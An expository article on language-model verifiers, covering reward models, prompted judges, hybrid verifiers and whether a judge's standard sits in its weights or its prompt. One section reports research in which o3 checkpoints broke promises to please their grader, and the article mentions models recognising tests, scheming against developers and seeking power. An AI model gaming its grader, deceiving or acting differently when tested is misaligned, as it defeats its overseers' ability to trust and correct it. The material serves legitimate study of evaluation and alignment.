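# Language-model verifiers that are both trained and prompted: where their objective sits

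## Prompted judges, trained reward models and models that are both

A language-model verifier is a language model that evaluates text, usually text from another model. It may check whether the solution to a math problem is correct, or mark a reply against a list of criteria. Developers use verifiers when no simple program can do the checking, and they use the scores to pick the best of several answers or to train other models. The standard a verifier applies can come from training, which sets the model's weights, or from instructions it is given with each case. Many recent verifiers have both, and it is not obvious which of the two determines what earns a high score, or whether rewriting the instructions would change the standard.

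"Judge" is the general word for a language model that scores or compares answers. "Verifier" fits best when the model checks whether an answer is correct. A judge's rubric is the set of written criteria it receives, from a single principle to a long checklist.

### Weights, prompts and training

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating. The weights are the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, and they change only when someone trains the model further. The prompt is the text the model receives each time it is used, and anyone with access to it can change it in seconds.

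Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on narrower data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply inputs with the outputs they want and adjust the weights to make those outputs more probable. For a judge, the input might be a question and an answer, and the output a critique that ends in a verdict. The loss, which training reduces, is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens of the wanted output. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) explains that input tokens do not count toward the loss. A rubric in the input therefore affects this kind of training only as context for predicting the critique.

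Reinforcement learning needs no model output to copy. The model writes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common version for judges. The model produces a group of attempts at the same input, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

advantage of attempt i = (reward of i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

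Suppose a judge writes four critiques of one pair of answers, and three reach the right verdict (reward +1) while one does not (−1). The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct critique gets an advantage of about +0.58 and the wrong one gets about −1.73. Training then raises the probability of every token in the correct critiques and lowers it for every token in the wrong one, with a cap on how far one update can move the model. If all four had reached the same verdict, their advantages would all be zero and the group would provide no training signal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, avoided such cases by using only comparisons that their judge had got right in two to six of eight tries for this stage.

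### The scalar reward model

The older kind of trained evaluator outputs a single number, r, and no text. Developers build it by adding a small output layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal representation of a question and answer into r. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same question, each pair labeled with the answer people preferred.

The link between numbers and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in full. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of preferring a to b is a's share of the two strengths added together. Writing each strength as e^r gives

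P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The loss for one pair is −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, it gives the human choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss is 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Training to reduce the loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

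Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. A score of −14.5 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same question, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLBFF*, a paper from Nvidia.

These formulas contain no rubric. The people who compared the answers may have followed a careful guide, but the data usually record only their choices. *RewardAnything* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model must then infer the standard from the outcomes, and that it can pick up an accidental regularity instead, such as a preference for long answers over accurate ones. The paper also notes that a customer-service chatbot may need brevity and a research assistant may need detail, so the same two answers should get different scores in the two settings, which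 a single implicit standard cannot provide. The usual scalar reward model gets no information about the setting unless the question reveals it. The ordinary remedy is to collect new preferences and train again, which takes considerable work. The reward model behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, learned from comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

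### The prompted judge

A prompted judge is a general language model that evaluates text by following a task description in its prompt, without fine-tuning for evaluation. The standard reference is Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave the practice its usual name and its first systematic test. They tried three formats: choosing between two answers, grading a single answer, and grading with a reference solution. For comparing two answers, they prompted the model to act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

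The same study contains an early sign that a prompt does not fully control a judge. The comparison prompt included an instruction to avoid any bias from the order of the answers, but the verdicts often depended on order anyway. When Zheng and colleagues had each judge compare two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, since people could not always tell the answers apart either, and all three models are long out of date.

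Other changes to the prompt had larger effects. Adding three worked examples of good judgments raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%. On ten math questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

A prompted judge gets only part of its standard from its prompt. If the prompt asks it to assess "helpfulness", its sense of what counts as helpful comes from its earlier training. Zheng and colleagues gave this as a reason to expect good results, since chat models had often already been trained on human preferences.

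Fine-tuned judges soon followed. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of tool-using agents, reports that JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts and showed position and format biases much like those of prompted judges. It also reports that Prometheus 2 added open weights and scoring against a rubric in the prompt.

### The hybrid verifier

A hybrid verifier is a language model fine-tuned for evaluation that reads criteria in its prompt and gives its assessment in words. Yu and colleagues contrast their model with a scalar reward model, which computes a score from a question Q and an answer X. Their model computes S(P, Q, X), where P is a principle in ordinary language.

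A grade-school problem in *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the question, answer, rubric, critique and verdict. The question is how much Tim saves by replacing a $60 cable package with Netflix at $10 a month and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, at 20% off. The answer under review prices the bundle at $8 and concludes that he saves $42. The one-line rubric is whether the answer is correct. In the critique, the verifier checks the solution step by step and marks the bundle price as incorrect, because the two services cost $20 before the discount and $16 after it. The verdict is "No", and the correct answer is $34. A classifier that output only a number had scored the same wrong answer 0.999 out of 1.

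That verifier always received the same question about correctness. A rubric could instead require the answer to show its arithmetic step by step. The $42 answer does, so a judge that follows the rubric should reply "Yes". A judge that still replies "No" because of the $8 is applying a standard from its weights. Wang and colleagues built a judge whose criterion can vary. It reads a conversation, a response and a principle such as clarity or absence of repetition, reasons about them, and ends with "Yes" or "No".

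It matters whether the rubric is an input to the judge or part of its output. Chen and colleagues trained a judge that, in use, receives only a question and two answers. It writes a rubric for that pair, gives a verdict on each criterion and then picks a winner. Its output looks like that of a hybrid verifier, but the user has no rubric to edit. Wang and colleagues criticize earlier judges that generate their own criteria for the same reason.

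The written critique is also weaker evidence of the standard than it appears to be, because citing the rubric does not prove that the rubric produced the verdict. Chen and colleagues compared their judge after supervised fine-tuning with a version further trained with GRPO, which was rewarded only for picking the right winner. Accuracy on the winner rose from 72.75% to 74.93%, but the judge's grounds for its choices became less sound. Its accuracy on the separate criteria, checked against references drawn from human feedback, fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. Adding rewards for the intermediate steps raised accuracy on the criteria to 65.75%, so the fault lay in the training signal and developers can reduce it.

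### Getting a number out of text

Selection and training both need a numeric score, but a judge that writes its verdict produces text. One solution is to compute the score from the probabilities behind the verdict. Zhang and colleagues use the probability of the token "Yes". Wang and colleagues use log p(Yes) − log p(No), which is zero when the judge is evenly split and about 1.39 when it puts 80% on "Yes" and 20% on "No". Both scores reflect the judge's confidence, which the word alone does not show.

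The judge can also write the score itself. In the DeepSeek paper *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the judge writes a critique that includes a whole-number grade from 1 to 10 for each answer, and a simple program extracts the grades.

A judge that writes critiques can produce a different one each time, so developers can run it repeatedly and combine the results. Zhang and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques. Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each run and add up the grades. Eight runs give totals between 8 and 80, which separate answers that a single grade would leave tied. A scalar reward model returns the same number every time, so running it again doesn't help.

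Judges that only compare pairs need an extra step to choose among more than two answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes two ways to do this. A knockout tournament finds a winner among n answers in n − 1 comparisons, or 31 for 32 answers. Comparing every pair takes 496 comparisons for 32 answers, but it rates every answer with the Elo method used in chess.

### What the score is for

Ke and colleagues distinguish two ways of using a verifier to get better answers from a model. The first searches among the model's outputs without changing its weights. In best-of-N, the model writes N answers and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps partway through an answer, the verifier scores them, and the search continues from the most promising.

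The choice of evaluator can make a large difference even when the candidate answers are the same. *Reward Reasoning Model* reports a test in which different evaluators picked from identical sets of 32 answers to questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. A scalar reward model picked a correct answer 56.3% of the time, and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did so 56.9% of the time. A 32-billion-parameter judge trained by reinforcement learning reached 89.8%.

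The second use is training. The policy, the model that writes the answers, produces attempts, and training updates its weights using the judge's scores as rewards. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, but within that limit the policy moves toward whatever scores well. In the training runs of Wang and colleagues, the policy never received the principle the judge used to score it, so the principle affected the policy only through the reward.

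The evaluator sets the objective both in best-of-N selection and in training. If it scores long answers higher, best-of-N returns long answers, and training produces a policy that writes them without further prompting. Anyone who can change the evaluator's standard can redirect the whole process, so it matters how that standard can be changed.

The kinds of evaluator no longer differ much in accuracy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, judges that write out text tend to trail scalar reward models on benchmarks. In a newer comparison by Chen and colleagues, their 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 81.5 over two standard benchmarks, compared with 80.6 for the best scalar model and 79.6 for the best prompted judge, though the prompted judges date from 2024. The kinds of evaluator differ more in how they take on a new standard.

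The table gives the usual case, but the boundaries are not perfectly sharp. Wang and colleagues also trained a fast version of their judge that still takes a principle as input but skips the critique and produces a score from a single token.

| Kind of evaluator | What it learns in training | What the prompt contains | How to change the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | The standard itself, inferred from people's choices between answers | The question and the answer, usually no criteria | Collect new preferences and retrain |
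| Prompted judge | General language ability and a general sense of quality; nothing specific to the evaluation task | The task, the criteria, the question and the answer or answers | Rewrite the prompt, within the limits of what the model will follow |
| Hybrid verifier | How to critique and reach verdicts, along with whatever standard the training examples favored | A rubric or instruction, the question and the answer or answers | Rewrite the rubric, retrain, or both, depending on how far training has fixed the standard |

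## What it means for an objective to sit in the weights or in the prompt

A hybrid verifier's score, r(x, y; c, θ), depends on the question x, the answer y, the criteria c in its prompt and its weights θ. A scalar reward model usually has no c, so it can be changed only through θ. A hybrid verifier can be retargeted by prompt, which means replacing c while θ stays fixed, or by retraining, which means updating θ.

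A judge with a new objective ranks answers as a careful reader of the new criteria would, however those criteria are worded. If a developer replaces "prefer the shorter answer" with "prefer the longer answer", the ranking should reverse, but it should not change if the new wording is "choose whichever answer is briefer". Some judges change their verdicts in the second case anyway, and how often they do so is their paraphrase sensitivity. A change in the scores therefore does not prove that training or prompting has given the judge a new objective.

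A judge's objective never sits in the prompt alone, because the weights give the rubric's words their meaning. But we can usefully say it sits in the prompt if, with the weights fixed, the judge's ranking changes to match the meaning of each new rubric. It sits in the weights if the ranking stays the same under every rubric. Most judges probably fall between these two extremes, and the same judge might follow rubrics about length but ignore rubrics about tone. A claim that a judge can be retargeted through its prompt therefore needs evidence from a range of criteria and cases. A judge's learned default is the standard it applies because of its weights when the rubric is vague, doesn't cover the case, or has no effect.

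### A formal definition

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) defines retargetability for any procedure that takes a parameter and picks among outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli wanted to show that such procedures tend to keep their options open, and that advanced AI systems might therefore seek power, but the definition is useful without that conclusion.

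Their running example is a simplified game of Pac-Man that ends when a ghost kills him, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. The parameter u lists the utility of each ending, such as 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry and 0 for the apple. An agent that maximizes utility then goes to the ghost. If someone swaps the first two numbers, the same agent goes to the cherry.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | u) be the probability of an outcome in A when the parameter is u. The procedure is "simply retargetable" from A to B if a single rearrangement φ of the parameter satisfies this condition:

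for every u with f(A | u) > f(B | u), f(A | φ·u) < f(B | φ·u).

With the ghost as A and the two fruits as B, swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's always turns a parameter that favors A into one that favors B. A stronger version requires that, for each parameter favoring A, n rearrangements lead to n different parameters favoring B. Turner and Tadepalli proved that at least n times as many arrangements of the same numbers then favor B as favor A. In the example, Pac-Man goes to the ghost under two of the six arrangements of 10, 5 and 0, and to a fruit under the other four.

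For a judge, the criteria c replace u, and A and B are two answers to the same question. The simplest rearrangement reverses the criterion, so that "prefer the more detailed answer" becomes "prefer the less detailed answer". A judge that chose A under the original criterion should then choose B.

The definition is too loose for judges because it can count a procedure that ignores its parameter as retargetable. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable from the ghost to the fruits, but one that picks one of the three endings at random is. It reaches a fruit two times in three under every u, so no u favors the ghost and the condition is met automatically. Turner and Tadepalli call this case trivial. A stricter test for judges would require reversal to work in both directions, from A to B and from B to A, and a definite preference under at least one rubric. This would exclude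 both a judge that always picks the same answer and one that tosses a coin.

A hybrid verifier has two parameters of this kind. Turner and Tadepalli treat retargetability in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a hard Atari game, as a property of the training process, which takes in a reward function and produces a trained player. The corresponding parameter for a judge is the set D of examples and rewards its developers train it on. Training on D produces weights θ(D), and the score is r(x, y; c, θ(D)). Developers can change D before training and c in the prompt afterwards, and success with one does not guarantee success with the other.

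The Atari case also shows that retargeting can fail for lack of ability. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, could not train a player to leave the game's first room, so no change to the rewards for keys and swords could send the player elsewhere. Similarly, a judge that cannot follow a proof would struggle to apply a rubric that rewards rigor, even if its weights contain no competing standard. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms tend to be more retargetable. However, they analyzed planning and reinforcement learning, and a better training algorithm is different from a judge that follows edited instructions.

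### Why a single prompt cannot settle the matter

Suppose a developer always uses the same rubric, c₀, which asks for the correct answer. One judge reads c₀ and applies it. Another learned to reward correctness in training and would do the same with a blank prompt. If their weights are θ₁ and θ₂, then

r(x, y; c₀, θ₁) = r(x, y; c₀, θ₂) for every x and y.

No test under c₀ can distinguish these judges, and both could get a perfect score on a benchmark that uses c₀. The difference appears only when the prompt changes. This is an identification problem, because the observations fit more than one explanation and collecting more of them under c₀ does not help.

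In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI faced the same problem with models that write answers. A model that does what its developers want and a model that does whatever its grader rewards behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers separated the two by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and the developers conflicted. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then received a task they could complete only by breaking a promise. A late checkpoint from a training run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader in its documents rewarded completion, and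 9% of the time when that grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The conflict was essential because changing beliefs about one party at a time did not show which party a model was trained to please. In preliminary tests on models trained to please a known party, behavior shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a certain coding style was preferred under EU law, reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law, and adopted the style. A test of a judge needs a similar conflict between the rubric and the learned default. If a judge already favors accuracy, its good verdicts under an accuracy rubric reveal little about the rubric's effect.

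Reversing a rubric is also better than removing it. On the earlier o3 checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking below its starting level, and Højmark and colleagues suspect the documents made honesty more prominent. A rubric about length could likewise make a judge more attentive to length in general. Comparing the rubric with a blank prompt would mix that effect with the effect of the instruction itself, whereas a rubric and its reverse both mention length.

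However, testing a judge with absurd criteria, such as a reversed rubric, can make it look less retargetable than it would be in normal use. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt, partly because a capable model might disbelieve an implausible claim or recognize a test and act accordingly. A judge told to prefer the less accurate answer might react the same way. If it keeps its verdict, it may be treating the rubric as a mistake, and it might still follow a more ordinary change, such as a request for shorter replies.

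### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A judge compares answer A, which is detailed, with answer B, which is brief. Its log-odds for A, meaning log p(A) − log p(B), are

d + w·s.

Here d is the learned default, which is positive when the weights favor A. The rubric's direction is s, which is +1 for detail and −1 for brevity, and w is the size of the rubric's effect. The Bradley-Terry model's sigmoid function turns the log-odds into a probability.

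Let d = 2.0 and w = 1.5. When the rubric's criterion is detail, the log-odds of A are 3.5 and its probability is 0.97. When the criterion is brevity, they are 0.5 and 0.62. The rubric changes the judge's confidence a lot, but the verdict is still A. With w = 2.5, switching from detail to brevity lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.38, and the verdict flips.

The example also shows how two prompts solve the identification problem. Under the rubric that asks for detail, an observer sees only the sum d + w. A sum of 4.5 could come from d = 2.0 and w = 2.5, or from d = 4.5 and w = 0, in which case the judge ignores the rubric. Under the reversed rubric, the log-odds are −0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Half the difference between the log-odds under the two rubrics gives w, and their average gives d. This assumes that requests for detail and for brevity have equally strong effects,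 which may not be true of real judges.

The reversal rate is the share of verdicts that flip when the criterion's meaning is reversed and the answers stay the same. In this model a verdict flips only if w is larger than the absolute value of d, so the rate depends on the cases as well as the judge. For example, on four pairs of answers with defaults of 0.5, 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, a judge with w = 1.5 flips on two. On a test with only close calls, the same judge would flip on all of them. Measured rates can be low. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of rubric artifacts, reports the expected reversal in 16.8% of cases for one set of answers and 32.2% for another. These rates could come from a judge that ignores its rubric in most cases, or from one that uses the rubric but has a default that usually outweighs it.

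Log-odds help separate these explanations. If d were 5.0 and w still 1.5, reversing the rubric would lower the probability only from 0.998 to 0.97, but the log-odds would still fall by 3.0, as they did when d was 2.0. Højmark and colleagues measured their gaps in log-odds because a probability already close to 0 or 1 has little room to change.

Whether the verdict flips can matter more than how far the probability moves, particularly when the judge's scores train another model. Suppose half the answers in a GRPO group are detailed and half are brief, and each answer's reward is the judge's probability of preferring it to one of the other type. With d = 2.0 and w = 1.5, a rubric favoring detail gives the detailed answers a reward of 0.97 and the brief ones 0.03, while a rubric favoring brevity gives them 0.62 and 0.38. Because GRPO standardizes rewards within the group, the detailed answers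 get an advantage of +1 and the brief ones −1 under both rubrics, so reversing the rubric doesn't change the training signal.

In a real judge, d combines many preferences. *JudgeProfile* (2026) estimates how much each of 87 attributes of an answer counts toward a judge's overall verdicts. Gemma-4-31B, one of Google's open models, gives more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B weights empathy above correctness. How much d conflicts with a given rubric could therefore differ a lot between judges.

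### Two things that retraining can change

Retraining can change the default d or the rubric's effect w. Suppose the developer wants brief answers and starts from the judge with d = 2.0 and w = 1.5, which still picks the detailed answer when the rubric asks for brevity. Retraining could change d from 2.0 to −2.0, or it could leave d alone and raise w to 4.0. The table shows both results alongside the earlier cases.

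| Judge | d | w | Probability of the detailed answer when the rubric asks for detail | Probability when it asks for brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original judge | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Judge with a larger rubric effect | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.99 | 0.38 |
| Judge that ignores the rubric | 4.5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Original judge, retrained to reverse its default | −2.0 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Original judge, retrained to follow rubrics more closely | 2.0 | 4.0 | above 0.99 | 0.12 |

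Both retrained judges pick the brief answer when the rubric asks for brevity, so testing only the new standard would not distinguish them. If the developer later changes the rubric to ask for detail again, the judge with the reversed default keeps choosing brief answers, while the judge with the larger w follows the rubric. Retraining for a new standard can therefore change a judge's default without making the judge easier to redirect by prompt.

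The training data affect which of these changes is likely. If every example has the same rubric, which rewards detail, and the detailed answer is always correct, the loss depends only on d + w. Raising d then reduces the loss as much as raising w, and nothing in the data favors a judge that reads the rubric. If instead half the rubrics reward detail and half reward brevity, and the correct verdict always follows the rubric, the log-odds of the correct verdict are w + d for detail and w − d for brevity. The original judge's average loss is then about 0.50. Setting d to zero reduces it to 0.20, and raising w reduces it further. Varied criteria therefore push a judge toward following its rubric, at least in a model this simple.

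In a language model, d and w describe the combined effect of billions of weights, not separate parameters, and both vary with the question and the criterion. One round of fine-tuning may change both, so its effect on how closely a judge follows its rubric has to be measured.

### The argument about search

Researchers have argued about a similar division in AI systems that plan. If a system has a general planning ability and stores its goal separately, replacing the goal should redirect the whole system. Alignment researcher John Wentworth (johnswentworth) based his proposal "Just Retarget the Search" on this idea in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

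Wentworth's proposal assumes that a trained model forms concepts similar to those people use and contains a general-purpose search process. Researchers would use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to find the concept they want the model to aim for, such as what its user intends. They would then find the search process and set its input to that concept. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, the risk that a trained model pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it for. Developers would still have to choose a good goal, which is the outer alignment problem.

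A follow-up essay, *What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022), describes the kind of search Wentworth had in mind, which takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan to achieve it. A route planner that can get from Los Angeles to Seattle can also get from Los Angeles to Sacramento, because the start and end points are inputs. It can also use the shorter route as a step in planning the longer one. Wentworth expects training to favor this design because one reusable method is more compact than many special ones. Efficient search also needs shortcuts, such as preferring roads that reduce the straight-line distance to the destination. Wentworth argues that these shortcuts depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so they would still work if the goal changed.

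This picture is the optimistic case for prompting a hybrid verifier. The weights would hold a general ability to evaluate, and the rubric would supply the goal. But Wentworth's intervention is stronger than a prompt edit because it writes the target directly into the model's internal state. A rubric works only if the model has learned to use the text as its standard.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that trained systems would have such a clean division. Shah argued that a model might compare ten plans or a million, but most of the important work would lie in deciding which plans to generate, and changing the goal would not necessarily fix that step. Another commenter gave the example of the chess engine Stockfish, whose search could in principle pursue a different goal, such as having as many pawns as possible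 at some point in the game. Its methods for estimating who is winning and its stored endgame solutions would then be useless. Wentworth replied that general methods can produce new shortcuts for new goals. Shah came to accept that a system could plausibly have the structure Wentworth described, but still expected real systems to be tuned more closely to what they were trained on.

Much as in the Stockfish example, a verifier trained on math solutions may learn quick ways to spot arithmetic errors that are little help in deciding which of two replies is kinder. Other skills carry over, such as finding the relevant passage or checking whether it meets a stated condition. How far a prompt can redirect a trained judge depends partly on which kind of skill it learned in training.

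### When the evaluator is itself prompted

OpenAI's o-series models, which spend extra computation on reasoning before they answer, changed the debate. In a later online discussion, Thane Ruthenis argued that if progress came from generating many candidates and discarding the bad ones, the search would be easy to retarget after all, because someone would only need to change one compact part of the system, either the prompt or the evaluator. The evaluator might be an external proof checker, or the model's own judgment of candidates against a target in its prompt.

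Shah agreed that near-future systems would be easy to retarget in this way, and noted that changing the prompt already redirects any chatbot. Shah said that if this remained true up to superintelligence, alignment would have turned out not to be a problem, and models would never have schemed against their developers or exploited systematic mistakes in human supervision. Proposals like Wentworth's are meant for a world where such problems do arise, so the ease of redirecting current systems does not show that the proposals are unnecessary.

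Ruthenis's argument works best when the evaluator is a proof checker. If someone replaces the theorem, the checker accepts only proofs of the new one. With a hybrid verifier, the evaluator is r(x, y; c, θ), and the prompt is only one of its inputs. In the worked example with w = 1.5, a best-of-N system still selects the detailed answer after its rubric switches from detail to brevity. Changing that result requires changing θ, which is far from compact. A developer can replace the judge with another model, and the software change may take only minutes. But the new judge also has a learned default, so the same question arises about its weights.

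Even a judge that follows its rubric perfectly can select only from the answers it receives. This is Shah's point about which plans get generated. If 1% of a policy's answers meet the new criterion, the chance that a batch of N contains at least one is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 28% for 32 answers and 92% for 256. More sampling can partly make up for how rare such answers are. Training the policy on the new scores can do more by making them more common, as long as the policy sometimes produces one that can be rewarded.

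Sampling more candidates does not remove the judge's default preferences. Suppose two candidates both meet the rubric's requirement for brevity, but one has a confident tone that the judge's weights favor. The rubric doesn't distinguish between them, so the judge picks the confident one, and a larger batch is more likely to contain such an answer. For the person who wrote the rubric, this is a systematic mistake in supervision of the sort Shah had in mind, and it can occur even when the prompt is very easy to edit.

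## Verifiers trained on one fixed question

The simplest trained verifiers get the same question in every training example, usually whether an answer is correct. Developers have mostly tested them with that question too, so there is plenty of evidence about their accuracy but much less about whether a new prompt would change what they check.

### How GenRM works

Zhang and colleagues introduced the verifier GenRM in 2024. Each training example for its simplest version contains a problem, a proposed solution and the instruction "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The target output is a single token, "Yes" or "No", and the data contain equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. If the verifier assigns 80% probability to "Yes" and 20% to "No", its loss is 0.22 when the solution is correct and 1.61 when it is incorrect.

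The full loss has a second part:

total loss = loss on verdicts + λ × loss on correct solutions

The second part trains the same model to write correct solutions itself, and λ sets its weight. Including this part improved the verdicts on every task Zhang and colleagues tried, but giving it too much weight made the verdicts worse.

A second version of GenRM writes a critique before giving its verdict. Its instruction is "Let's verify step by step", and the training target is a critique followed by the yes-or-no question and the verdict, so the model learns to write the question itself. In one test case, GenRM and a scalar verifier, both trained only on grade-school problems, scored an incorrect solution to a high-school problem. The solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should have been −13. GenRM's average probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques was 0.438, while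 the scalar verifier gave the solution 0.827.

In the main test, a verifier built on Gemma2-9B, a small open model from Google, chose among solutions by Gemini 1.0 Pro. This raised the share of problems solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 73% to 93.4%. The same verifier, which was not trained on any MATH problems, raised the share solved on that harder set from 28% to 44.6%.

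The scalar verifier needed 6.4 times as many candidate solutions to match GenRM on MATH. The critiques made most of the difference, since GenRM without them was only about as good as the scalar verifier or slightly better. GenRM also beat a prompted judge that wrote 32 critiques per solution, even though the judge, Gemini 1.0 Pro, was a more capable model than Gemma. These models are now old, but the comparison is still informative because Gemini also wrote the critiques GenRM was trained on.

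### Why the standard comes from the labels

GenRM's instruction is the same whether the right verdict is "Yes" or "No", so it provides no information about which one to give. The verifier can reduce its loss only by using features of the problem and solution that predict the label. For a problem x, a solution y and the fixed instruction I, the loss is lowest when

p(Yes | x, y, I) = the share of "Yes" labels among cases like x and y.

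The right-hand side does not contain I. Training rewards the correct output under this one instruction and does not directly constrain the output under any other instruction.

When a verifier is trained on one fixed question, the labels determine what training rewards. Suppose a developer kept the question "Is the answer correct?" but swapped the labels, so that every wrong solution got a "Yes". With enough training, the verifier would approve wrong solutions. If the developer instead kept the original labels and changed the question to "Is the answer short?", the verifier would still learn to check correctness. The wording does affect where training starts, because a language model already has some idea of what "correct" and "short" mean, so a sensible question probably reduces the number of examples needed.

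A model that could follow a changed question before training on a fixed one may still be able to afterwards, because the loss doesn't penalize reading the instruction. But some fine-tuned judges lose part of this ability, and developers who want to strengthen it vary the criteria during training.

A verifier can also learn a standard nobody intended from its labels. In math, labels often record only whether the final answer is right, so a solution that reaches it by faulty reasoning counts as correct. Labels can also correlate with superficial features of the text. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) tested a simple rule on the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of proofs with human verdicts. The rule called a proof incorrect if the problem contained the word "triangle", correct if the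 text contained three hyphens in a row, and incorrect otherwise. It matched 65% of the human verdicts in the test set, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate sections with hyphens. A verifier trained on such labels can reduce its loss by learning these cues, regardless of its prompt.

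### How a reference solution gets into the weights

Information in one model's prompt can end up in another model's weights. Zhang and colleagues generated GenRM's training critiques for grade-school math by giving Gemini a problem, the solution under review and a reference solution that reached the right answer. They kept the critiques whose verdicts matched the labels, removed the reference solution, and trained the verifier to write the same critiques from only the problem and the solution under review.

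The reference mattered because checking the verdict is a weak filter. A critic that guesses between "Yes" and "No" is right half the time, so many bad critiques pass. With the reference, Gemini could more easily find the actual mistake, and verifiers trained on the resulting critiques performed much better.

In use, GenRM has no reference solution, so it has to find mistakes with what it learned in training. This is useful because new problems rarely come with a solution. But nobody can correct an error in a reference by editing GenRM's prompt, because the prompt never contained the reference. Similarly, if the model writing the critiques followed a rubric that the trained verifier never saw, the verifier could learn to apply the rubric, but its users would have no rubric text to edit.

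### Verifiers that check each step

Later verifiers of this kind check every step of a solution, so they need a label for every step. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, obtained these labels without human graders. A second model wrote between 32 and 128 completions from each point in a solution, and the share that reached the known answer was the estimated chance of success. A step counted as correct, meaning roughly that it kept the solution on course, if the chance after it was at least 0.8 times the chance before it. A step that lowers the chance from 60% to 54% is therefore correct (a ratio of 0.9), but one that lowers it from 60% to 42% is incorrect (a ratio of 0.7), even if it contains no mathematical error.

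Zhao and colleagues tested how changing this rule affected a 7-billion-parameter version of the verifier on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step in a solution, if there is one. The F1 score is high only if a verifier both finds errors and leaves correct solutions alone. The average F1 was 75.2 with the 0.8 threshold, 72.3 when a step passed only if it did not lower the chance of success at all, and 73.2 when a step passed as long as any completion succeeded. These small differences came from changing the labels, not the instruction.

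QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, wrote the training critiques and also wrote and ran code to check the steps. Zhao and colleagues discarded every solution where any of QwQ-32B's verdicts disagreed with the labels, which removed about half the data and left 23,000 examples. A verifier trained on the same data without critiques or code scored 60.0. Averaging eight critiques per step raised GenPRM's score from 75.2 to 80.5, above the 78.3 of a scalar model about ten times its size. Among prompted judges, GPT-4o scored lower than GenPRM, at 61.9, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini scored higher, at 87.9. GenPRM's formula for the score includes the problem, the steps, the critiques and the code's output, but no criterion that a user could replace.

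In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 critiques from QwQ-32B-Preview, which they had asked to review solutions step by step. They kept only critiques in which every step's verdict matched a human label. The critiques required about 8,000 step labels, while the scalar verifier they trained for comparison used 712,000. After each critique, they appended the question "Is the solution correct?" and took the score from the probabilities of "yes" and "no".

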